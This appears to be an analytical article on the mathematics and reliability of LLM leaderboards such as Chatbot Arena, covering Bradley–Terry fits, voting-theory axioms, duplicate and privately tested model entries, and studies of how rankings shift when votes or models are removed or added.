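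- D and B have the same opponents, A and C. D tied with A and beat C, while B tied with both, so D ranks above B.
- A and B each have two ties, A with B and D, and B with A and C. If B ranked level with A or higher, D would rank above C, and A would have matched B's results against stronger opponents. A would then have to rank above B, which is a contradiction. So A ranks above B.

If C beats D instead, the table is the old one with A and B swapped and C and D swapped, so B must rank above A. But only the vote between C and D changed, and under independence of irrelevant matches that vote should not affect the order of A and B.

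In a round-robin, counting wins meets both conditions. With uneven schedules, no method can meet both, and counting wins violates self-consistency. In the ring, it ranks A and B equal whichever of C and D beats the other, although A has tied with the stronger of those two models in one case and B has in the other. Csató points to chess tournaments in which players face different opponents, and those with weak opponents collect points more easily.

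The Bradley–Terry fit violates independence of irrelevant matches. Its equations set each model's actual wins equal to its expected wins, so if A and B have the same results but A faced stronger opponents, A must receive a higher score. Suppose each pair in the ring has 100 votes, D beats C 70 to 30, and the other pairs split evenly. The fit puts A about 36 points above B. Reversing only the C–D result puts B above A by the same margin.

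Pool independence fails on the same ring. If B wins 52 of its 100 votes against A and D still beats C 70 to 30, A leads B by about 25 points. Removing C puts B ahead of A by 14 points. Weighting pairs equally doesn't change this, because every pair that has met has the same number of votes and the other pairs have none.

Csató also considers a milder condition, under which votes among other models must not affect the order of A and B if A and B have met each of those models equally often. A Bradley–Terry fit meets this condition, because the equations for A and B then have the same form and the model with more wins gets the higher score. On Arena, equal weighting brings two models of the same generation close to this case if they have met the same opponents, but a model from 2023 and one from 2026 are far from it.

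| Method | Free of cycles | Independence of irrelevant matches | Self-consistency | Pool independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting wins | yes | yes | only with equal votes per pair | no |
| Bradley–Terry fit | yes | only with equal votes per pair | yes | no |
| Majority of direct votes | no | yes | no | yes |

### What the fit guarantees

*Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) examines whether a broad class of maximum-likelihood rankings, including Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model, satisfy four conditions from voting theory.

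These rankings meet a form of Pareto efficiency, a counterpart of Arrow's unanimity. If A beats B in most of their votes, and has more wins and fewer losses than B against every other model, A cannot rank below B. If it did, swapping their scores would make the recorded votes more probable. The rankings also meet monotonicity: an extra vote for A over B raises A, and lowers B, relative to every other model. But that extra vote can also make two models that took no part in it change places. In one of three randomly generated tables that Noothigattu and colleagues plotted for Thurstone's model, extra wins for one option over another made the remaining two swap.

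The rankings fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires the fitted order to follow the majorities whenever these form a consistent order. Suppose A beats B 3 to 2, A beats C 3 to 2, and B beats C 10 to 1. The majorities give the order A, B, C, but the Bradley–Terry fit puts B about 55 points above A. If C's one win over B is held fixed, B ties with A at four wins over C and moves ahead at five.

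To estimate how often this happens, Noothigattu and colleagues drew the three win rates at random between 50% and 100%, always with majorities in the order A, B, C. The Bradley–Terry order disagreed with the majorities in 16.6% of cases. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the exact share is one in six, which follows from comparing total wins. Real models' win rates aren't spread evenly over that range, so this result is weak evidence of how often Arena's order departs from the majorities.

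The rankings also fail separability, which requires that if two sets of votes each rank A above C, the merged votes do too. Suppose that in January A beats C 6 to 4 and C beats B 100 to 1, while in February A beats C 6 to 4 and B beats A 100 to 1. Each month's fit puts A above C, but the fit to the merged votes puts C first, B second and A last. Csató's *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments* (2017) proves that every self-consistent method can reverse a shared order this way, even when all players have played the same number of matches. An arena that merges votes across months, languages or kinds of prompt runs this risk with any method that adjusts for the strength of opponents.

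Noothigattu and colleagues regard both failures as understandable. The fit overrides a weak majority on one pair to match much stronger preferences on other pairs. In the merged example, 200 lopsided votes outweigh a margin of four.

Their positive results assume that every option has a score of its own. In chatbot training, developers instead fit a function that computes a score from an answer's content. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) found in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that Bradley–Terry and its generalisations fail basic axioms in this setting. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives a linear-programming method that satisfies both Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency. This result does not conflict with Arrow's theorem, because pairwise majority consistency applies only when majorities do not cycle.

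### Benchmarks in which tasks vote

The same problem appears in benchmarks without human voters. We can treat each task in a benchmark as a voter that ranks the models by their results. A model's mean win rate is the share of rival models it beats on a task, averaged over tasks. Without ties, ranking by mean win rate gives the same order as the Borda count, so the order also depends on which models are included.

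In 2024 Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt used Arrow's theorem to argue that benchmarks of this kind face a trade-off between diversity and stability. Diversity is how much the order of the models varies from task to task, and stability is how well the overall ranking withstands irrelevant changes. If the order were the same on every task, adding or removing a model could not reorder the others, but a benchmark whose tasks measure different abilities has no such guarantee.

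Stanford's benchmark suite HELM has ranked models by both mean win rate and mean score. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that HELM began with mean win rate because its tasks used different metrics, which are hard to average. In 2025 its HELM Capabilities leaderboard used the mean score instead, partly because mean win rate depends on which models are present and partly because it reacts to tiny differences in scores. A model's mean score depends only on its own results, so pool independence holds. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, because the mean uses the size of each score as well as the order. However, points on different tasks must be comparable. An arena cannot use mean scores with its present votes, because they record only which answer a user preferred.

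Gordienko and colleagues also found an advantage in mean win rate. They asked how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to move it to first place, assuming it then scored perfectly on those tasks and nothing else changed. They computed this for 22 models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table gives the number of tasks needed for the median model.

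| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks, pair by pair | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

A perfect score on one task can raise a mean a lot, but it can add only one task's worth of wins to a win rate. This advantage is less clear among models already near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.49% of models could reach first place with five tasks or fewer under mean win rate, against 0.33% under pairwise majority. The analysis also keeps the set of competing models fixed, so it measures resistance to training on test data but not to entering more models, the manipulation to which mean win rate is most vulnerable.

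Pairwise majority has pool independence but can produce cycles. In both benchmarks, though, Gordienko and colleagues found a model that beat each of the others on a majority of tasks, so there was no cycle at the top.

### Whether a third model should matter

Whether failing pool independence is a defect depends partly on what a vote represents. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) describes two views. In the first, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, a correct ranking exists and each ballot is a noisy estimate of it. In the second, there is only a range of opinions, and the result should be a consensus as close to them as possible.

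If there is a correct ranking, A's and B's results against C are evidence about how A and B compare, so ignoring them wastes information. In a pool of 427 equal models with 100 votes per pair, a joint fit would cut the standard error of the gap between A and B from 35 Elo points to about 2.4. Matching that precision with direct votes alone would take more than 21,000 of them. If two models have never been compared directly, the only evidence about their order is indirect.

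Suppose a buyer is choosing between models A and B, and 55% of users prefer A to B. If a ranking puts B first because B does better against C, the buyer can fairly object that C is not on the shortlist, so results against it seem irrelevant. The objection is stronger when the makers of A, B and C decide which models enter the pool, since one of them could change the buyer's choice by adding or removing a model, without improving any.

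The disagreement is about whether votes against C measure the same quality as votes between A and B. If the product rule holds, they do, and only sampling error can reorder A and B when C is removed. If the rule fails, more votes give a more precise average over the pool, but that average can put A and B in an order that most users would reject. In that case, a buyer can't rely on the order just because the standard error is 2.4 points. We therefore can't decide from the axiom alone whether Arena's use of third models is a fault, and the size of the departures from the product rule matters more.

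At the usual 95% confidence level, about 400 direct votes between two models can establish a 55-to-45 preference, but a 51-to-49 preference, typical of neighbours at the top of Arena's list, takes about 9,600. Most pairs have far fewer, so a buyer who refuses indirect evidence will usually have to treat the two models in such a pair as tied.

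## Simulation and live submission: entering copies of the same model

A company can enlarge the pool by entering an existing model again under a second name. The copy might change the order of the other models, which would be a failure of pool independence. It also gives the company another chance at a lucky score. These two effects have different causes, and either can occur without the other.

### Copies when every vote follows the formula

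Hays and colleagues chose assumptions that favour Arena. Every model has a fixed quality, every vote follows the Bradley–Terry formula, and every pair gets the same number of votes. Each company has a set of distinct models and decides how many copies of each to enter. The platform can't tell copies from distinct models, so it fits one score per entry and ranks the entries by score.

Companies in this setup care only about finishing first, but may want to do so on several lists. A company might want to have the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) or the best model below a certain price, and each company decides how much each list matters to it. Without multiple lists, the setup couldn't explain why companies enter models that can't lead overall, as OpenAI did with its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025.

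Hays and colleagues call the first consequence of entering a copy the "lottery ticket" effect. The copy gets its own random draw of votes, and the company benefits from the better of the two results. Suppose 20 companies enter one model each and all 20 models are equally good. Each company has a 5% chance of coming first. If one company enters its model twice, its chance rises to 2 in 21, or 9.5%. With five copies its chance is 21%, and with 20 copies it is more likely than not to win.

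The other consequence is the "new competitor" effect. Users now compare the copy with the other models, and those votes go into the joint fit. A strong copy beats most models, while a weak one adds to their wins, so the copy can raise or lower any model's chance of ranking first, including the original's.

This effect is the one that matters for pool independence, because these extra votes can reorder the other models. In their main text, Hays and colleagues give the square-root limit described earlier on how much a newcomer can change any existing model's chance of coming first. Their full result has a second term that shrinks only as the number of models grows, so more votes alone do not bring the limit to zero in a pool of fixed size. This term matters for models so close in quality that the votes have not separated them. The constant in the square-root term can also depend on the number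 of models.

The limit applies to probabilities, so the order on a particular day can still change. Two equally good models may swap places when a third is added, but adding it doesn't change the chance that either ranks above the other. Under these assumptions, a copy can reorder close rivals, but the company that enters it has little idea which of them will gain.

### When a copy is worth entering

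An extra copy helps the company if the lottery-ticket effect outweighs any harm from the new-competitor effect. Hays and colleagues show that this happens when, on lists that matter to the company, the model has at least some minimum chance of coming first and there is at least that same minimum chance that none of the company's models does. Copying a model with no real chance of winning doesn't give it one, and a company that is certain to win has nothing to gain from a copy.

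For any fixed minimum, an extra copy raises the company's expected payoff once the pool has enough models and enough votes per pair. The theorem doesn't specify how many are enough, so it can't be used to determine whether Arena has reached that point. As votes accumulate, the best model also wins more reliably and fewer models meet the condition. The theorem therefore applies mainly to near-ties, which are common at the top of Arena's list.

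To estimate the gains, Hays and colleagues took Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true qualities of the models on its largest leaderboards. They generated artificial votes from the Bradley–Terry formula and gave each pair of models the leaderboard's average number of votes. Then they added one to five copies of one model at a time, refitted the scores and recorded the rank of the best-placed copy.

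Some models rose seven places or more with a single copy. On the leaderboards for coding, expert prompts and longer conversations, which have fewer than 30 votes per pair, certain models gained around eight places on average. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which has more votes per pair. Further copies brought further gains, each a little smaller than the last.

The models that gained most had many others close to them in score, so a few lucky points moved them up several places. The very best and very worst models gained almost nothing, because scores are more spread out at the ends of the list and a model that never falls below third place can rise by two places at most. The theorem is about winning, but the largest simulated gains are in the middle of the list, where rising eight places does not put a model first unless it is also competing on a narrower list.

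The simulation gives every copy a full set of new votes. On a real site, visitors cast a limited number of votes, so copies would take some from other models and make every model's score noisier.

Hays and colleagues also ran the simulation with their own correction, which removes the advantage of having a luckier copy. The average gain fell to about zero, though a few models still rose by around two places. Those remaining changes come from the new-competitor effect, which suggests that this effect is small when the formula holds. But the changes are in the copied model's own rank, and the simulation doesn't show how often two other models swapped places. It also assumes the formula is true, so it can't show any reordering caused by differences between voters.

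### Copies when voters disagree

By contrast, Procaccia and colleagues let voters' preferences differ but rule out luck by assuming that every observed win rate equals the true one, as it would with unlimited votes. They study chatbot training, where people usually compare single answers, but the same mathematics applies when people compare models.

They call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of an item barely changes the existing scores. More exactly, for any tolerance δ there must be a distance ε such that a new item within ε of an existing item changes no existing score by more than δ and receives a score within δ of that item's. Distance is measured between the items' features, such as a numerical summary of a text. An exact duplicate is at distance zero, so it must leave every existing score unchanged.

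The usual fit, with a small penalty to keep scores finite, fails this test. The failure can be harmless, because adding an item can shift the zero point of the scale. The proof by Procaccia and colleagues shows a more serious failure, in which adding a copy changes which item ranks first. The proof uses three groups of voters, each following its own Bradley–Terry model. The table gives each item's strength for each group, and the odds that a voter in that group prefers one item to another are the ratio of their strengths.

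| Share of voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 30% | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 30% | 1 | 100 | 10 |

Across all voters, A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time. A has the highest average win rate. With a negligible penalty, the fit places A about 21 Elo points above B.

Adding an exact copy of C gives B another opponent that it usually beats and A another that usually beats it. B moves into first place, about 17 points above A. Because the order flipped, at least one of their scores must have moved by a definite amount, even though the copy is at distance zero from C. No ε can therefore meet a tolerance smaller than that amount. More votes would not help, because the win rates contained no sampling error.

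The company that made C gains nothing from this, since both copies of C tie for last. The company that made B benefits. If it had copied its own model instead, it would have widened A's lead, because A beats B. When luck plays no part, a company may do better by adding copies of a rival's model that its own model beats. Researchers have also simulated this tactic on recorded votes.

Procaccia and colleagues followed the theorem with a small experiment on descriptions of Paris. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write descriptions focused on food, art or romance, and then play three kinds of reader. The readers' tastes followed the pattern in the table, with romance as A, art as B and food as C. For example, 40% of the readers really liked romance, were mildly interested in art and had no interest in food.

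The first dataset had 1,000 comparisons between descriptions on these three topics. The second also had 1,000 but added a fourth topic, restaurants, which is a near-copy of food. Procaccia and colleagues trained a neural network on each dataset to score descriptions, and averaged the results of 20 runs. Romance had the highest average score with the first dataset and art with the second, as expected from the proof.

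Chance alone might explain the change, although Procaccia and colleagues argue that the datasets are too large for that. If the simulated readers matched the win rates in the proof, romance would collect only about 20 more wins than art in the first dataset, with a standard error nearly as large. The readers were also a language model instructed to follow tastes that the researchers had designed to produce the problem. The theorem doesn't depend on this experiment, which they offer as an illustration, and they draw no conclusion about how common such cases are.

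On a real site both effects occur together, and their relative size depends on the number of votes. A score based on 1,000 fairly even votes has a standard error of about 11 points, so the higher-scoring of two identical entries scores, on average, about 6 points more than a single entry would. At 51,000 votes each, the advantage is less than 1 point. The effect of disagreement does not shrink as votes accumulate, but in a pool as large as Arena's, one copy is likely to move other models by only a fraction of a point. Luck is therefore the bigger concern for a newly listed model. Disagreement matters more for established models when the pool contains large families of near-copies.

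### Two identical entries on the live site

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test of copying on Arena itself. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete there. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that the two were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* reports confidence intervals of about ±27 points for the higher score and ±20 for the lower, so the two intervals overlapped. With intervals that wide, chance would produce a gap of at least 17 points between identical models about one time in three. The result is good evidence that identical models can end up several places apart on the live site, but it is only one trial, so it is weak evidence about how far apart they usually are.

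The 17-point gap also overstates what the company could gain. A company that submits only once gets one of the two results at random, so choosing the better one adds half the gap on average, or 8.5 points.

LMArena objected that the paper had left out the confidence intervals and that nothing showed the two copies would rank differently. (It quoted slightly different scores, 1054 and 1069.) The objection had some merit at the time, because the two copies could have shared a rank. Under the unique ranks that Arena adopted later, the higher-scoring copy would be five places above the other.

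The experiment does not settle the question of pool independence, because the paper does not compare the order of the other models with and without the second copy.

The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059 with nine models between them. Each version did slightly better on some benchmarks, so the 38-point gap may reflect a real difference in quality as well as luck.

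### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* used these submissions to support a broader complaint about unreleased models. Between January and March 2025, its researchers collected 5,864 comparisons from the site and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They used the replies to identify 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google on the main leaderboard. According to the abstract of the NeurIPS conference version, one company tested 27 variants before releasing a model that took second place.

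In the copying that Hays and colleagues studied, every entry stays public. A company that tests privately can instead release the variant with the best score and withdraw the rest. LMArena denied that it had favoured anyone, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025.

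Both sides accept that the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, but they disagree about how much. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants. The revised version of May 2025 is inconsistent, because the main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants while the summary of findings still gives the older figure. Neither the published abstract nor the text of the conference slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues gives a figure for the gain. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

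The results differ mainly because the simulations let different things vary. The 100-point simulation drew the variants' true scores from a normal distribution centred on 1,200 and took the highest. It involved no votes, so there was no voting luck and the whole gain came from finding a variant that really was better. The size of that gain depended on how widely the researchers let the true scores vary, a criticism made in LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. LMArena instead simulated identical submissions, starting from real Arena data and fitting the Bradley–Terry model. Because no submission was better than another, the whole gain came from luck in the votes.

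A rough calculation reproduces both results. The table shows how many Elo points higher the best of several variants scores, on average, than a single variant. The first two columns of results assume identical variants and votes that split about evenly. The last column assumes that the variants' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 65 points, the spread needed for the best of ten to average a 100-point advantage.

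| Variants tested | Luck only, 3,000 votes each | Luck only, 30,000 votes each | True differences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 37 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 100 |
| 20 | 12 | 4 | 121 |
| 50 | 14 | 5 | 146 |

The 14 points for 50 variants is close to LMArena's 11, and ties would bring it closer because they make votes less noisy. The revised estimate of 50 points for 20 variants requires a spread of about 27 points, more than four times the spread that chance alone produces at 3,000 votes.

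Neither assumption describes private testing exactly. Companies test variants that differ, so an estimate based on luck alone understates the total gain. The two versions of Aya-Vision-32B suggest that true differences could amount to tens of points, but they are only one pair, and nobody has shown that 65 points is a typical spread.

LMArena argues that true differences between variants are no problem, since a benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is reasonable if the company releases the variant it tested, because users do prefer it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* responds with a second simulation, in which a company with weaker models on average tests several and overtakes a company with stronger models that enters only one. Even then, the list can rank the two released models correctly, but it is unfair that only one company had help choosing its entry.

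Luck, by contrast, puts a model above others that users like just as much. LMArena responds that new votes soon wear this advantage away. If a company picks a variant after 3,000 votes and those votes still count toward its rating, an 11-point advantage falls to about 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes and to about 1 point after 27,000. If the site discards the test votes, as Hays and colleagues recommend, the advantage disappears at once.

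LMArena also promised to label a released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. If the test votes stayed in the fit, an 11-point advantage would still be between 6 and 7 points when LMArena removed the label, about the gap between the top two models in November 2026.

New votes reduce the company's advantage less when all the copies remain public, because every copy keeps collecting votes and the company can always cite whichever is ahead at the moment. Going from 3,000 to 30,000 votes cuts the advantage of a single privately chosen variant by nine tenths, but cuts the advantage of many public copies by only about two thirds.

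## Re-analysis of recorded votes: removing and adding other models

Recorded votes allow a direct test of pool independence without the assumptions about how people vote that simulations require. An analyst deletes every vote that involved model C, refits the scores, and checks whether the remaining models keep their order. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, anyone can audit the leaderboard this way with the votes the company releases. However, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the released sets omit votes on unreleased models, and that LMArena often removes duplicates and suspicious votes before releasing the data.

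### Why a deletion needs a control

Researchers skip C in the original ranking when comparing it with the new one, so that no model counts as having moved just because C is gone. If A and B still swap places, the votes involving C may have systematically favoured one of them, or the swap may come from the loss of data, since deleting thousands of votes shifts every estimate a little, whichever models the votes involved.

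The effect of losing data is easy to estimate. If a score has standard error σ and we delete a random fraction *f* of the votes, the new score differs from the old one by typically

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}$$

Deleting 6% of the votes therefore moves a score by about 25% of its standard error, and deleting 14% moves it by about 40% of its standard error. These shifts are enough to reorder some neighbouring models that are a point or two apart.

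A control deletes the same number of votes at random and refits the ranking, which measures how much reordering comes from having less data. Only reordering beyond that amount is evidence that the votes involving the removed model, C, mattered. The control is slightly too strict, because deleting a random vote usually removes data on two of the remaining models, while deleting a vote involving C removes data on only one. If all models are equally good and meet equally often, random deletion shifts the gaps between the remaining models about 1.4 times as much as chance would when C is removed.

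The random-deletion control can also be too lenient. Removing C takes more votes from a model that met C unusually often than a random deletion would, so that model's score can jump by chance alone. A closer control would remove from each remaining model as many votes as it had against C.

### Removing families and single models from 100,000 votes

Fleisig and colleagues ran the test on a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. For each model, they found the families of other models (all the Claude models, for example) whose presence raised and lowered its rank most. The most influential family moved a model one to four places up or down.

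Claude models had the strongest effect. For 12 models, the Claude family caused a larger drop in rank than any other family did, and for 10 models it caused the largest rise. Fleisig and colleagues think this is because the strongest Claude model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took part in about 14,000 votes, while the next most active model took part in 10,000. Some models also ranked higher because of others in their own family. The presence of the other Gemma models raised one version of Google's Gemma 2 by two places, and the presence of the other Claude models raised Claude 3 Sonnet by two.

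Single models had smaller effects. For 42% of models, at least one other model's presence raised their rank by one place or more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet again had the largest effect, raising six models by one to three places.

Random deletion explained only part of this movement. The gains from the presence of the ChatGPT, Llama and Command-R families were larger than random deletion could produce. For single models, Fleisig and colleagues compared each removal with five random deletions. The real removal had a larger effect than the random ones for 38% of models.

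Some of that 38% is probably due to chance. With five random trials, a removal that had no effect of its own would still beat all five up to one time in six. The researchers also searched all the other models for the one whose removal helped each model most, which makes large chance results more likely. But the random deletions disturbed the data more than the removals did, which makes the 38% more convincing. On balance, the study is good evidence that pool independence fails on real Arena votes, and that removing one model typically moves another by a place or two, if at all.

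### The most influential model in a smaller sample

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) used a different method to choose which model to remove. They worked with several sets of comparisons, mainly Arena-55k, which has 57,477 votes on 64 models. For each model, they estimated how much removing it would change the whole ranking. They then removed the model with the largest predicted effect and refitted the scores.

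Removing that model took out 6.2% of the votes. Of the 63 models left, 28 changed rank, one of them by ten places, and the top ten had five changes. The paper's summary mentions moves of up to 13 places and six changes to the top ten, but those figures come from basketball data, which ranks NBA teams instead of models.

The ranking changed less than this result suggests. Oyarhoseini and colleagues report Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair. It fell by 0.030, which means that about 29 of the 1,953 pairs formed by 63 models changed order and more than 98% did not. A single model that climbs ten places accounts for ten of those changes and moves ten other models down one place each.

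The study doesn't compare removing a model with deleting the same number of votes at random. It does compare targeted and random changes to individual votes, but those involve at most 30 votes, while removing the model deleted about 3,600. A model in Arena-55k has about 1,800 votes on average, so its score has a standard error of about 8 Elo points. If the 64 scores were spread evenly over 400 points, losing 3,600 votes at random would reorder roughly eight pairs. Removing the model reordered 29, but the researchers chose it from the 64 because it had the largest predicted effect. A move of ten places is hard to explain by chance, unless the model that moved had few votes or had met the removed model unusually often.

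The number of comparisons a model took part in was the best predictor of its influence, but the correlation was only 0.41, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation unexplained. The clearest exception was in basketball, where the most influential team accounted for only 0.5% of games.

### Close scores make ranks fragile

So many models move partly because many were nearly level to begin with. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, measured this on the same 57,477 votes. They looked for the smallest set of votes whose deletion would change the leader, and refitted the scores each time to confirm the change.

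Deleting just two votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each vote, a user had preferred the answer of a much weaker model, one ranked 45th and the other also far down the list. Surprising losses affect a score more than expected ones, but deleting two of them from a model with 1,800 votes still raises its score by only about one Elo point. The top two models must therefore have been about one point apart, while the standard error of a typical score in this sample was about eight points.

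So the leader's rank was almost no evidence of its quality, and an event that changes that rank need not be important. Random deletions lead to the same conclusion. When Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the votes at random, the leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials. In eight other sets of comparisons, the leader kept first place in every trial.

Ranks that account for uncertainty were more stable. Under Arena's old rule, which let models share a rank when their confidence intervals overlapped, it took 29 deleted votes to change which models were in first place. A larger gap between the leader and the next model also made first place more stable. Displacing the leader took 38 deletions after Huang and colleagues removed the second-placed model with all its votes, and 63 after they removed the models in second to fifth place.

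The next table compares the two studies. The middle columns show what happened when Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential competitor, and the last column shows how many votes or games Huang and colleagues had to delete to change the leader.

| Comparisons | Share removed with the competitor | Others that moved | Largest move | Deletions to change the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
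| Arena-55k (57,477) | 6.2% | 28 | 10 places | 2 |
| Arena with an AI judge (49,938) | 6.2% | 25 | 5 places | 9 |
| Arena for image questions (about 29,800) | 14.1% | 2 | 2 places | 28 |
| Arena for web development (10,501) | 23.2% | 5 | 2 places | 18 |
| MT-Bench with expert judges (3,355) | 30.3% | 0 | none | 92 |
| NBA basketball (109,892) | 0.5% | 27 | 13 places | 17 |

The last column gives upper limits, because a search can miss a smaller set. In their own search, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed five votes on Arena-55k and 179 on the web-development arena.

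MT-Bench, a set of 80 carefully written test questions, kept its order even after losing nearly a third of its votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and well-chosen questions separate models more clearly. The benchmark also had only six models, with wide gaps between them, so they were unlikely to swap places. We can't tell from the table whether better judging or the shorter list made the difference.

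Huang and colleagues also checked which votes were responsible for each swap. They repeated the search for the top three, five, ten and twenty places, and every vote they had to delete involved at least one of the two models that changed places. Votes among other models also affect the fit, as the theory shows, but each has a weaker effect than a vote involving A or B. This helps explain why removing a whole model, C, can matter more than its lack of connection to A and B might suggest. Removing C deletes all of A's and B's votes against it, which affect their scores directly.

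### Adding ten copies of a rival

Fleisig and colleagues also tested adding models. For each of the 55 models, they found the other model whose duplication would raise its rank most, added ten copies of that other model, and refitted the scores. The largest rise was 15 places, from 19th to 4th. Most rises were between one and seven places, and the average was 2.7.

The experiment assumes that each copy repeats the original's results exactly. If the original won 40 of 70 votes against some opponent, so did every copy. All the copies then get the same score, and the effect on every other model is the same as counting each of its votes with the original eleven times. Removal counts those votes zero times, so the two experiments change their weight in opposite directions, but adding ten copies changes it much more.

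Real copies would collect new votes, and assuming that they repeat the recorded ones multiplies the effect of luck. Suppose 100,000 votes are spread evenly across all pairs of 55 equally good models, or about 67 votes per pair. Luck in a model's 67 votes against C normally has almost no effect on its score. When those votes are counted eleven times, luck typically moves the score by 6 or 7 Elo points. If a researcher then chooses to copy whichever of the 54 possible rivals helps the model most, luck alone raises its score by about 15 points on average, which was half the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's November 2026 table.

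Fleisig and colleagues report no random control for this experiment, so we can't say how much of the average rise was luck. Another of their results suggests that luck was not the main cause of the largest rises. They repeated the test on samples from a quarter of the original size to twice the size, and the largest rise was slightly bigger in the bigger samples. If luck were the main cause, it should have been smaller, because luck matters less when there are more votes. But this comparison uses only the largest rise in each sample, and the samples larger than the original reuse its votes, so they repeat whatever luck it contained.

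Like the simulation by Hays and colleagues, the experiment adds votes and removes none. A typical model in this set has about 3,600 votes, so ten copies add about 36,000, over a third of the original total.

As in that simulation, how far a model rose depended heavily on its neighbours. Two of the best predictors were the number of models within 50 points above it and the distance to the next one up. The jump from 19th to 4th may therefore reflect a crowded part of the list more than an unusually large change in score. (Fleisig and colleagues also tried a weighting of the votes that limits the largest jumps.)

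### Models that stop playing

Arena keeps the votes of retired models in the fit, so retiring a model does not change the pool. If the true win rates stay constant and follow the Bradley–Terry formula, retirement only makes the estimates less precise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that retirement can do more damage to the rankings when the prompts change.

The prompts on Arena do change over time. According to the same paper, 23.9% of them were in languages other than English in April 2023, and 43.5% were in January 2025. The share of prompts about mathematics and coding also grew. If a model left in 2023, its score and other models' results against it are based on the questions people asked then.

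The paper illustrates the problem with a simulation of four models, A to D, whose relative strengths vary between two kinds of task. B, for example, beats D in 90% of votes on the first kind but in only 20% on the second. The simulation has two phases of 1,000 votes each. Most prompts in the first phase are of the first kind, and most in the second phase are of the second kind. The researchers fitted the scores once with all four models playing throughout and once with D retired after the first phase. With D retired, B and C ranked higher than they did when all four played throughout, and A and D ranked lower.

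The votes between B and D show how this happens. If each phase contained only one kind of task and both models played throughout, B would win about 55% of their votes overall, a lead of 35 Elo points. If D left halfway, B's share would stay at 90%, a lead of 382 points, because their votes would come only from tasks that users now seldom ask for and would include none of the tasks where D is better. The weights that Arena introduced in July 2025 would not correct this, since they change how much the pair counts but not the 90%.

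The simulation shows that retiring models can reorder those that remain, but it doesn't measure how often or by how much this happens on Arena. The researchers invented the win rates, and a drop from 90% to 20% is extreme. They also treat the ranking from all 2,000 votes as the true one, but a user choosing a model today might care only about the second phase, and neither ranking describes that phase alone.

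The number of models this could affect is better documented. By April 2025, Arena had retired 205 of the 243 public models in the paper's data without announcing it, cutting their chance of appearing to almost zero. Its public code listed only 47 as retired. The retirement rates were 80% for proprietary models, 87.8% for open-weight models and 89% for fully open-source ones. These modest differences mean that open models more often have scores based on old prompts.

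Arena's written rule at the time allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if two newer models in the same series existed, or if more than three companies offered a better model at the same or a lower price. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found this rule too vague to check, partly because it joined the conditions with "and/or". The paper proposed retiring the bottom 30% of each group (proprietary, open-weight and open-source models) once their rankings had settled.

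In its reply, LMArena promised to explain more clearly how it retires models and to mark the ones it has retired. That answers the complaint about secrecy but does not address changing prompts. Arena still keeps the votes involving retired models. The drawback is that these votes record what users preferred on older prompts, but deleting them would remove links between models that were never compared directly.

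### When the comparisons fall apart

The Bradley–Terry fit depends on those links. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites a condition that Lester Ford proved in 1957. The votes determine a single set of finite scores only if, however one divides the models into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other.

The condition can fail in two ways. If the groups never met, the votes show how models compare within each group but not between groups. Adding 500 points to every score in one group would fit the votes equally well, so the order of two models from different groups is arbitrary. If the groups did meet but one won every vote between them, widening the gap between their scores always makes the votes more probable, so no finite gap fits best. Software may still return scores in either case, but the gap between the groups then comes from a technical setting, such as a penalty on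 large scores.

The paper also simulates 2,000 votes on seven models. The fitted order matched the true one when any two models could be compared, but the four weakest models came out in the wrong order when each model could be compared with only some of the others.

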